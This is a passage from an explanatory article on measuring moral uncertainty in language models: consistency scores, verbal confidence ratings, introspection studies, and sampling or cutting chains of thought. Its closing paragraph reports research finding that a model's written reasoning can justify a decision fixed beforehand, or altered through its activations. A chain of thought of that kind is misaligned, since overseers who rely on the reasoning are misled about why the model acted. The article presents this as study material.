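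The next step converts the five rules for each question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The score depends on the distances d between them. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, uses distances, while the later paper prints similarities in their place. Taken literally, the later formula wouldn't give a perfectly consistent model a score of 1. Combining the earlier distances with the later scaling gives:

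pᵢ = Σⱼ d(i, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ d(i, j)

SaGE = 1 − D × H(p) / log n

Here n is the number of rules, D is the average distance between them, and H(p) is the entropy of the values pᵢ. Identical rules score 1. The researchers also calculated the score directly from the answers.

| Model | Score from answers | Score from rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.243 | 0.252 |
| OPT 13B | 0.312 | 0.318 |
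| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent, but a score of 1 isn't a realistic ceiling. In the earlier version of their paper, the paraphrased questions scored only 0.860, although they were meant to be equivalent. The ranking is also doubtful. GPT-3.5 leads on answers but falls behind Falcon and Llama on rules, and the earlier version swaps the answer scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

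A larger problem is that the score measures how far apart the texts are, not whether their verdicts disagree. When the rules are all equally far apart, the entropy term cancels and the score is 1 − D. Five rules that support the same verdict for different reasons, each 0.6 from the others, score 0.40. If three identical rules oppose two identical ones in similar words, at a distance of 0.3, the score is 0.82, so the model with the settled verdict looks much less consistent than the divided one. In a check on 500 questions, the scores from rules had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments of whether pairs of answers meant the same. That was better than the older measures of text similarity that the paper tested, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

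Raising the temperature made answers to a repeated question less consistent but hardly affected consistency across paraphrases, which suggests that wording affected the answers more than random sampling did. This finding fits later work better than the scores do.

Nokhiz and colleagues have since looked for logical contradictions instead of measuring distances. Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated each reply into formal statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and the researchers checked whether the three replies to related questions contradicted each other. This method can detect the conflict between "you must" and "you must not" however similar the wording, but it still doesn't isolate the verdict. With two possible verdicts, at most two of the three pairs of replies (67 percent) can conflict over the verdict. The highest contradiction rate they found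 was 78 percent, which must therefore include conflicts over conditions or reasons.

### Are verdicts the right unit?

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that research on moral competence focuses too much on verdicts. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 68 evaluated verdicts and 52 compared them with a reference answer. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, so reaching a particular verdict shows little about competence. They would rather ask whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it is consistent across morally similar situations, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. They also object that the test cases come with the relevant features already picked out, when identifying those features is most of the task.

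Much of this doesn't apply to measuring uncertainty. We can count how often a model recommends the repairs without deciding whether the repairs are right. Consistency is on Snoswell and colleagues' own list, and checking it means comparing verdicts across cases. A person who asks for advice also has to choose one option, so a change of verdict matters to them even if the model gives good reasons each time.

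Reasons are also harder to code. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and models judge 500 short moral cases and choose reasons from fixed lists. People agreed on 88 percent of the verdicts, but when they had to pick a single reason, they agreed 63 percent of the time on cases about excuses and 73 percent on cases about fairness. An entropy over reasons would therefore contain much more classification error than an entropy over verdicts. None of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether the justifications that models gave had produced their verdicts.

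The objection applies more strongly to treating a stable verdict as a settled moral view. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each matched the human majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of Machidon and colleagues' cases, but gave a different mix of reasons. A single model could likewise recommend the repairs on every run, sometimes because of the promise and sometimes out of respect for the dead, and its verdict entropy would be 0. If the experimenter removed the promise from the story, the verdict might split, and coding the reasons in the original replies would give some warning of that.

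## Asking the model how confident it is

Asking for a confidence rating takes one extra question, and it works on models that don't expose their token probabilities. But "How confident are you?" has several meanings when the answer is a moral verdict. If a model refuses to help a dying mother, its rating could refer to the chance that refusing is right, how strongly the reasons favour refusing, how often it would refuse again, or how many people would agree. The prompt has to specify which of these the model should rate.

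| Meaning | Prompt | What could test the number |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the verdict is correct | "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that refusing is the morally right choice?" | There is no agreed answer key |
| Strength of the reasons | "How much stronger are the reasons for refusing than for assisting? 0 means equally strong, 100 means overwhelmingly stronger." | Whether it falls when a reason for refusing is removed |
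| Chance of the same verdict again | "If you received this question in 100 new conversations, in how many would you refuse?" | The sampled verdict frequency |
| Share of people who agree | "Out of 100 adults in Britain, how many would refuse?" | A survey using the same question |

The four numbers can differ without being inconsistent. Someone who finds two moral theories equally likely, but always chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, may refuse every time. They would then answer 50 to the first prompt and 100 to the third.

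*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) distinguished two similar meanings of confidence when it asked people about choices such as how much money to give away. Participants rated how certain they were that their choice was the best one given their preferences, and separately guessed how many other participants had chosen in the same range. The researchers paid a bonus for accurate guesses but couldn't do the same for certainty ratings, because many of the choices were partly subjective and had no correct answer to score against.

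The third meaning is the easiest to test on a moral question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, treats calibration as a model's accurate description of its own behaviour over repeated samples. On factual questions, that behaviour is how often the model is right, so testing the description requires an answer key. Testing a model's description of how often it refuses only requires counting its refusals.

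### Timing and the earlier answer

A prompt can ask for the rating before the verdict, in the same reply, or afterwards in a separate call. According to *CALIBER* (2026), a rating given before an answer estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while one given after estimates the chance that the particular answer is correct. In the mother's case, only a later rating can be about the refusal itself. On questions with known answers, later ratings usually predict correctness slightly better, with the largest gains in mathematics, according to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).

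Asking for the rating in a separate call keeps the request from influencing the verdict. That call should show the model its earlier answer, or the model may rate a different answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives a usable prompt, which repeats the question and the options, quotes the previous answer and forbids reasoning. The model then picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each shown with its probability range. The labels include "Less than even" and "Better than even" but none for an exact tie, so a version for moral questions needs one in the middle.

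The confidence a model reports in an answer can depend on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), six open models rated their confidence in answers to MMLU questions. The same answers appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. Ratings averaged 18 percentage points higher on a percentage scale when the answer appeared as the model's own, and 27 points higher on a scale of seven phrases. The gap on the percentage scale ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B. Attributing the answer to the user improved calibration on MMLU. On a moral question nobody can tell which rating is better calibrated, so the experimenter should present answers the same way throughout.

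A useful check is to show the model each verdict in turn as its earlier answer, including the one it didn't give, and ask how confident it is. If it gives 85 when shown refusing and 80 when shown assisting, the two probabilities add up to 165 instead of 100. Most of the confidence then comes from agreeing with whatever answer is shown, and only 5 points depend on the verdict. *Beyond Sycophancy* similarly told models that they had earlier taken positions they never took. As another check, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) asks for the probability that an answer is wrong and subtracts it from one.

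### Words as numbers

Some experimenters ask the model to describe its confidence in words and convert the answer to a number, but there is no standard conversion. On the seven-phrase scale in the MMLU study, "high" counts as 0.83 only because the researchers spaced the phrases evenly from 0 to 1.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) had 19 models assign a probability to each of 11 expressions of likelihood, ten times each. The models' estimates put the expressions in the same order as people's and were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But the models' average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and most models also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do.

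Models and people don't always give opposite words probabilities that add up to 100%. The average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96% for the models and 85% for people. So for people, "unlikely to be wrong" implies a chance of being right that is about 15 points higher than "likely to be right" does, compared with about 4 points for the models.

Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and, in a new query, turn the word back into a number. Most models were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance. The paper cites earlier work in which models interpreted the same expression as a higher probability when it was applied to a statement they believed. A judge model that converts "it is likely that refusing is right" into a number might therefore give a higher number if its own verdict is that refusing is right. Printing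 a probability range beside each label avoids this problem.

Researchers can also measure confident language without asking the model for a rating. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted words such as "clearly" in the models' explanations, subtracted the number of words such as "perhaps", and divided by the explanation's length. A 200-word explanation with one "clearly" and three uses of "perhaps" scores -1 per 100 words. The score doesn't separate hedges about the verdict from hedges about other things, and a model may hedge about the mother's prognosis while being firm about the verdict.

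### Ratings near the top of the scale

When asked how confident they are, models tend to give the same few high numbers. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), six models answered questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78 to 92 percent of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68 percent of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79 percent of those were correct. GPT-5.2 most often chose 95, and 85 percent of the answers with that rating were correct.

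A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang scored how much the ratings captured of the information available for telling right answers from wrong ones, with 1 meaning all of it. The narrower scale raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, ratings still clustered near the top, which suggests that the models were partly giving familiar high numbers instead of adjusting their ratings to the range.

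People use the middle of the scale more than models do. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), nearly 35 percent of human responses gave an answer a 50:50 chance of being right, making this the most common response. People estimated that they were right 70 percent of the time, and they were right 66 percent of the time.

High confidence ratings can be accurate when a model is usually right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash well calibrated on science questions (GPQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). High ratings are a problem when wrong answers get them too. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, four systems rated their confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 94 to 99 percent of all their answers and 88 to 94 percent of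 their wrong ones.

A rating of 90 on a moral dilemma therefore means little by itself. It is more informative when compared with the same model's ratings on clear cases, although a model that gives 95 for its confidence that a driver should brake for a pedestrian has only 5 points left to express greater confidence.

### Llama's ratings on trolley problems

The confidence ratings in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* are bunched in the same way on moral questions. The study used 31 trolley problems that set five lives against one. Fifteen varied how to divert the trolley, from pulling a lever to bribing a bystander, and sixteen varied who the people were. The model rated its confidence out of 10 in every response. In the first group, all the ratings were 8 or 9, although 4 of the 15 responses made no definite choice. The table counts all 31 responses by rating.

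| Rating | Definite choice | No definite choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 11 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |

The ratings carry some information. They averaged about 8.5 for responses that made a definite choice and 7.4 for the others. Every response rated 9 made a definite choice, and no response rated below 8 did. But more than half of all the ratings were 8, and both kinds of response received 8s.

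When a model gives no verdict, it is unclear what its confidence rating refers to. For the standard lever problem, Llama wrote that there was no one right answer, presented pulling the lever as "a common argument", and then gave its confidence as 8. It may have been rating the argument, or producing the kind of number that usually follows such a request. On factual questions, by contrast, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that when models say they don't know, their confidence is almost always near zero. Experimenters should code the verdict first and exclude ratings that have no verdict from any average.

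The subject of the question could also explain the four low ratings, which all came from problems that varied people's identities. One of these problems set five members of the user's family against a stranger. According to the study, training may have made the model cautious about choosing between groups of people. Among the problems that varied the mechanism, all four responses without a choice got an 8, and so did 6 of the 11 with a choice. There was also only one response per problem, so a problem rated 6 might get an 8 on another run.

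Stated confidence may reflect a model's readiness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer factual questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, numerical ratings ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 51 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The ratings were typically about 20 percentage points better at ranking answers the model later kept above answers it withheld. Token probabilities were not reliably better at one kind of ranking than the other.

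This result is encouraging for moral questions, which have no answer key, because an experimenter can still observe whether a model commits to its verdict. After the model rates its confidence in a verdict, the experimenter could ask it in a separate call to either give the user that verdict or reply that the question is unsettled. If the ratings predict that choice, they measure something about the model's behaviour. A model might still withhold a verdict because it was trained to be cautious, so the test also needs clear cases on equally sensitive subjects.

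### Training a model to state its consistency

Developers can train models to give more informative confidence ratings. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 52 percentage points before training that penalised confident wrong answers, and by about 5 afterwards. That method needs correct answers to train on, so training a model to report how consistently it answers seems better suited to moral questions.

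Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a version of this with Gemma 3 4B, after publicly registering the method and success criteria. Before training, the model gave a near-maximum confidence rating to 97.7 percent of its answers to trivia questions, and ranked right answers above wrong ones only 55 percent of the time. Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and set a target confidence based on how many were correct, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. The registered plan kept only the questions whose most frequent answer was correct.

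The trained model's ratings were no better than chance, at 51 percent, and its accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent. The filter had removed 893 questions, most with a target of 5 percent, so nearly all the remaining examples taught the model to state high confidence.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the registered plan. This time the ratings ranked right answers above wrong ones 77 percent of the time. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at 50 percent, so the improvement came from the targets themselves. But the successful model rated almost every answer either 5 or 95, and its accuracy still fell to 50 percent. Only 15 percent of the training questions had both right and wrong answers, so few of the targets were intermediate.

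The targets also did not measure consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, but its target here would be 5 percent. For a moral question, the target would have to be the share of runs that agree with the verdict. The training set would also need many questions on which the model's verdict varies between runs. Recent models give nearly the same verdict every time on most dilemmas, so a set of unselected dilemmas could fail in the same way as Cacioli's first attempt.

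### Can a model report its own probabilities?

A model can state the right probability without access to its own probabilities. If nearly every model refuses in the mother's case, any of them could guess "95 out of 100" from general knowledge about language models. We can test for access by checking whether a model predicts its own answers better than a similar model predicts them.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran this test on 21 open models. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, then asked the model which sentence in each pair was better English. They correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were nearly identical, trained in the same way from different random starting points.

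The more alike two models were, the better one's answers predicted the other's probabilities, and a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. For a moral version, an experimenter could ask a model how likely it is to refuse in each of 200 dilemmas, then compare its answers with its own refusal rates and those of a nearly identical model. If the answers correlate at 0.60 with its own rates and 0.59 with the other model's, they are no evidence that the model has special access to its own probabilities.

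Predicting sampled verdicts is also difficult because their frequencies depend on the temperature. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a sentence and say whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy and "low" after a factual one. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than when they judged another model's sentences. A model that reports low confidence after reading the hedges in its own moral advice may likewise be doing something any reader could do.

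Some evidence suggests that models have a limited degree of self-knowledge. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers help others predict its behaviour better than explanations from a different model that gave the same answer. The comparison models came from other families, though, so their explanations may have helped less because those models were less similar to the one being predicted.

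In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. They sometimes did so before the injection had affected any text they could have read, so in those cases they could not have inferred the concept from their own output. Lindsey still calls the ability "highly unreliable", and noticing an added concept is a different task from reporting the probabilities of two verdicts.

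*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. In the tests it examined, a simple classifier given only the input text did as well as the models' own reports. It also discusses an experiment that trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights, such as how much one feature of a product should count. The models' reports of those weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. The models couldn't have guessed random weights from common sense, but the training may have taught them facts about their preferences, which they could then recall without observing how they made any particular choice.

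*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on moral questions. The researchers gave a model each of 196 ethical dilemmas ten times, with written reasoning, to measure how often it chose each action. They also asked it, without reasoning, to predict that choice and, separately, to answer the dilemma directly. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its direct answers were. Across this and three other tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, but unlike the grammar study, this comparison didn't control for how similar the models were.

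Asking for a prediction may also have changed how the model handled the dilemma. In Qwen3-32B, it spread the model's attention more widely over the prompt. Naphade and colleagues suggest that this leads to a broader analysis, as written reasoning would. The model could then reach its reasoned verdict more often without using any information about its own probabilities. Researchers could test this by asking for a careful one-word answer without mentioning prediction. If those answers match the reasoned choices as well as the predictions do, the improvement comes from considering the dilemma more carefully.

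## Measuring reasoning models after a long chain of thought

After a long chain of thought, the answer token mostly repeats the verdict already reached in the reasoning, so its probability is weak evidence of how another run would end.

Suppose a model writes ten chains about the dying mother. Six end in refusal (A) and four in assistance (B), and the model assigns 0.99 probability to the chosen letter each time. The entropy of the answer token is about 0.08 bits after each chain. The average probability of A over the ten chains is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Measuring the answer token's entropy after only one chain would miss more than 90 percent of this total.

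In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) found a similar loss of information on questions with known answers. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text, answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. In the version that answers directly, a wrong "yes" had a higher answer entropy than a right one 90 percent of the time. In the version that reasons first, the figure was 49 percent, no better than chance. The average entropy of the tokens in the chain of thought still ranked the answers correctly 65 percent of the time.

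The reasoning version gave only 34 wrong "yes" answers, so these figures are rough. Another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B, kept most of the signal, with 72 percent for the answer and 76 percent for the chain. Singal attributes the difference to training.

Chain entropy can't replace repeated runs, though. It includes uncertainty about how to phrase each sentence, which may not affect the verdict. It can also miss uncertainty about the verdict itself. According to *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (2025), entropy can stay low at every position in a chain while the final answer changes from run to run.

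### Spread within and between chains

The pooled entropy splits in the same way as it did for question forms, with chains in place of forms:

total entropy = average entropy within chains + average divergence between chains

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the model has written its reasoning. These three invented models have the same total.

| Probability of refusal after each chain | Total entropy (bits) | Within chains | Between chains |
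|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 after six chains, 0.01 after four | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 after five chains, 0.25 after five | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 after all ten | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

A single chain is enough to measure the third model but badly misrepresents the first.

Machine learning researchers use a formula of the same form to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. That formula averages over possible values of the model's parameters. Here the parameters are fixed and only the sampled text differs, so the between-chain term doesn't measure what the model failed to learn. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026), which splits the entropy of rankings in this way, includes the same caveat.

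### Sampling whole chains

The most direct method is to sample verdicts as before, letting the model finish its reasoning each time. Without token probabilities, the verdict counts give only the total entropy. But when the model is nearly certain of its verdict at the end of every chain, almost all of that entropy comes from different chains reaching different verdicts.

Most of the cost comes from the length of the chains. In Madur's study, Qwen3.5-397B used an average of 2,639 reasoning tokens per moral question. Testing one scenario in 12 question forms with 20 runs each would therefore take about 630,000 tokens. Small studies are still affordable, since Madur estimates that ten runs of 100 scenarios on five models, with reasoning on and off, would cost about $100.

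Agreement among a handful of chains is only a coarse measure of uncertainty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on questions with known answers, including 499 on philosophy. On these, agreement between two chains ranked right answers above wrong ones 64 percent of the time. Agreement among eight chains did so 72 percent of the time, which only matched a single stated confidence. Averaging agreement and stated confidence over two chains raised the figure to 77 percent. It is unsurprising that a second signal helped, since two chains can only agree or disagree. Moral questions have no answer key for checking such a combination, and averaging would merge two measurements that may differ for good reasons.

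Sampling also requires decoding settings that let the chains differ, and at temperature 0 the chains hardly differ. Where the provider doesn't fix the temperature, the recommended value still varies between models. Del and colleagues used the developers' recommended temperatures, which were 1 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for Qwen3-30B. Differences in entropy between models run at different settings could come partly from those settings.

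### Forcing an answer midway

Cutting a chain of thought short shows which verdict the model would give at that point. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. After every 512 tokens, they copied the chain so far, closed the reasoning block in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original chain continued. On a moral question, the experimenter can ask for a single-letter answer and read that letter's probability at each cut.

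This forced answer can differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek model already had the right answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence saying that it had made an error and that the answer should be a specific wrong number. Answers forced immediately afterwards were right 32 percent of the time. When the model kept reasoning instead, its final answer was right 94 percent of the time, almost the same as without the insertion.

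A chain about the dying mother might likewise list the reasons for helping her before the reasons against. An answer forced after the first list could be "assist" even if nearly every continuation would end in refusal. The experimenter should therefore also sample several continuations from each point where the chain is cut. If 90 percent of forced answers are "assist" but only 10 percent of continuations end in that answer, the forced answers reflect the latest argument more than the conclusion the model would eventually reach.

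The results also depend on how the experimenter cuts the chains. Among 240 chains, cutting every 1,024 or 512 tokens found five that had a right answer early and lost it by the end, while cutting every 256 tokens found seven. Some chains that had reached the length limit gave an answer even without the text that forces one, and in 86 percent of these cases the forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong. Zhou, Rong and Lin conclude that the forcing text matters little. For a study of close moral decisions, though, a 14 percent disagreement is large enough to justify trying more than one forcing text.

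Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut each chain at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", where the argument may change direction, instead of at fixed intervals. They let the model finish from each cut and measured the entropy of the resulting answers. All the completions share the opening of one chain, so their entropy can't replace the entropy of answers from independent chains.

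All of these methods need the full text of the reasoning and a way to make the model continue from it. In Madur's study, Anthropic and OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning, while the company hosting DeepSeek and Qwen returned the complete text. Cutting a summary in half doesn't give the first half of the original reasoning, so for many commercial models researchers can only sample whole runs.

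### Finding when the verdict settles

Forced answers can also show when a model decides. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the moment of commitment as the first point at which the model's eventual answer leads by at least 2 in log-odds (a probability of about 88 percent) and keeps the lead from then on. They tested Qwen3-4B on simple questions, such as whether a sum is even. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before its answer appeared in the text.

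The definition of commitment uses the final answer, so an experimenter can apply it only after the chain has ended. It also depends on which wordings count as each answer. Checking commitment with greedy decoding doesn't work. Continuing a greedy chain from any point reproduces the same ending, so every chain would seem committed from its first word.

Scoring the options at fixed fractions of the chain takes less compute than scoring them at every token. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored them after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each chain. Of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers, 33.8 percent were in the lead by the midpoint and stayed there. This figure doesn't show how early the right answers settled. A moral study has no wrong answers to select, so it should report when the answer settled in every chain.

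Averages over the chains still running can be misleading, because chains on easy questions tend to finish early and leave the harder ones. In one comparison by Zhou, Rong and Lin, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but losing the finished chains, most of them correct, lowered the average by 16.8. On a set of dilemmas, the average entropy could similarly rise with length even if no chain became more uncertain. Following the same chains from cut to cut avoids this problem.

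### Length and reconsideration

The length of a chain is easy to record, and providers that hide the reasoning often report how many tokens it used. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, tested whether length reflects uncertainty. They adapted 210 everyday inferences from an existing set of commonsense questions and had 25 to 30 people rate how likely each one was. One inference was that someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped air into it. Eight reasoning models rated each inference 30 times.

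Gemini 3 reasoned longer about inferences on which people's ratings varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, with weaker correlations of at least 0.30. Reasoning length was much less closely related to how long people took to respond, and the highest correlation was 0.25. On almost every item, the models' ratings varied less between runs than people's ratings varied from person to person. A long chain of thought may therefore indicate that a question divides people, even when the model gives much the same answer each time.

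The length of a chain of thought is useful mainly for comparing questions within one model at one reasoning setting. A detailed story may produce a longer chain simply because there is more to discuss. Singal found that a cut-off for suspiciously long chains on one set of questions didn't carry over to another.

Reconsideration is a more specific signal. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 chains of thought from three of the reasoning models whose verdicts had changed with the set-up of the task. A judge model found signs of reconsideration, such as checking an assumption or raising a counterargument, in 45.8 percent of them. When a model reconsidered in all three set-ups, its verdicts agreed across them 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it reconsidered in none. If one model reconsidered a story, the others did so 85.2 percent of the time, which suggests that reconsideration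 depended mainly on the story.

The overall correlation between reconsideration and stability was only -0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. Reconsideration could help an experimenter choose which dilemmas to sample more heavily, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace the sampling.

### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

Madur compared the majority of each model's three verdicts with reasoning on ("thinking") to the majority with reasoning off or at its minimum ("instant"). The 100 scenarios consist of 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about moral values such as loyalty and fairness, 10 pairs of paraphrases, 10 sets of three that vary a person's demographics, and 10 current controversies such as autonomous weapons.

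| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed with thinking (%) | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, instant | Paraphrase pairs with matching verdicts, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

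Qwen wrote 80 times as much reasoning as Claude, so "thinking" was hardly the same treatment for both. Claude rarely changed its verdict (1 percent) after about 33 tokens of reasoning, but that result can't be extended to a long chain. Some of the changes could also be noise, since verdicts varied between identical runs on up to seven scenarios. The models changed their verdict less often than the ethical theory they named as its basis, which changed in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios.

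Madur measured agreement between the five models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Alpha was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. On the 21 scenarios where the instant verdicts weren't unanimous, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking. The 95 percent interval for that gain runs from -0.05 to 0.36, so there may have been no gain.

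The gain is harder to interpret because Madur selected the disputed scenarios by whether their instant verdicts differed. A disagreement that arose by chance might not recur in a second batch of runs, with or without thinking. Agreement on the 79 unanimous scenarios fell from 1.00 to 0.95, which would also be expected from this selection. A second batch of instant runs would show how much agreement on the disputed scenarios rises without reasoning.

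Even a clear rise in agreement between models would not show that any one of them had become more certain. Suppose each of five models repeats its own verdict in every run, but three permit an act and two forbid it. The models disagree, although each has an entropy of 0. If instead all five permit the act in 60 percent of runs and forbid it in the rest, their most likely verdicts agree, although each model has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Three runs per scenario are too few to detect the second case reliably.

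### Reasoning about other people's disagreement

If reasoning pushes a model towards one answer, it might also make the model worse at recognising that people disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using 60 set-ups that varied the type of reasoning, the model's size, the use of examples and how the model expressed its estimate. They used social media posts that people had labelled for hate speech or emotion, and chatbot replies that people had compared for helpfulness. In the main analysis, the models estimated what share of people would choose a given label.

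The study compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, with ordinary chat models. It tested the chat models both with and without an instruction to reason step by step. On items that strongly divided people, the R1 models beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning improved the ordinary models in 70 percent of comparisons. Making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped.

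The averages are more mixed than the first of those figures suggests. When the prompt contained no examples, the R1 models' estimates on divisive items were worse than those of ordinary models reasoning step by step on all five datasets, but better than those of ordinary models answering directly on four. The worse estimates therefore seem to come more from the R1 models' training than from reasoning itself. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the R1 model's output focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took account of people's different backgrounds.

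These models were predicting other people's labels, which is a different task from reaching their own verdict. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item on which 60 percent of people choose one label. A model that predicts that label with complete confidence is right about the majority, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40 percent who chose differently.

### Resolved doubt or early commitment

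Reasoning often makes verdicts less variable, but not always. In the yes-no study, it made Claude Opus 5 far more decisive and GPT-5.5 slightly less decisive. When verdicts vary less, the reasoning may have resolved a real conflict, or the model may have committed to a verdict early and then argued for it. Comparing an answer the model is forced to give before any reasoning with the verdicts of ten full chains distinguishes some of these possibilities. In these invented cases, the answer token has a probability of 0.99 at the end of every chain.

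| What happens | Probability of refusal before reasoning | Verdicts of ten chains |
|---|---|---|
| The model is committed from the start | 0.99 | Ten refuse |
| The chains converge | 0.50 | Ten refuse |
| Each chain commits separately | 0.50 | Five refuse, five assist |

There is some evidence that a model can commit to a decision before it starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activations whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations and the decision changed, the chain of thought often justified the new decision. Choosing whether to use a tool isn't a moral decision, but the result shows that a model's argument can come after the choice it supports.

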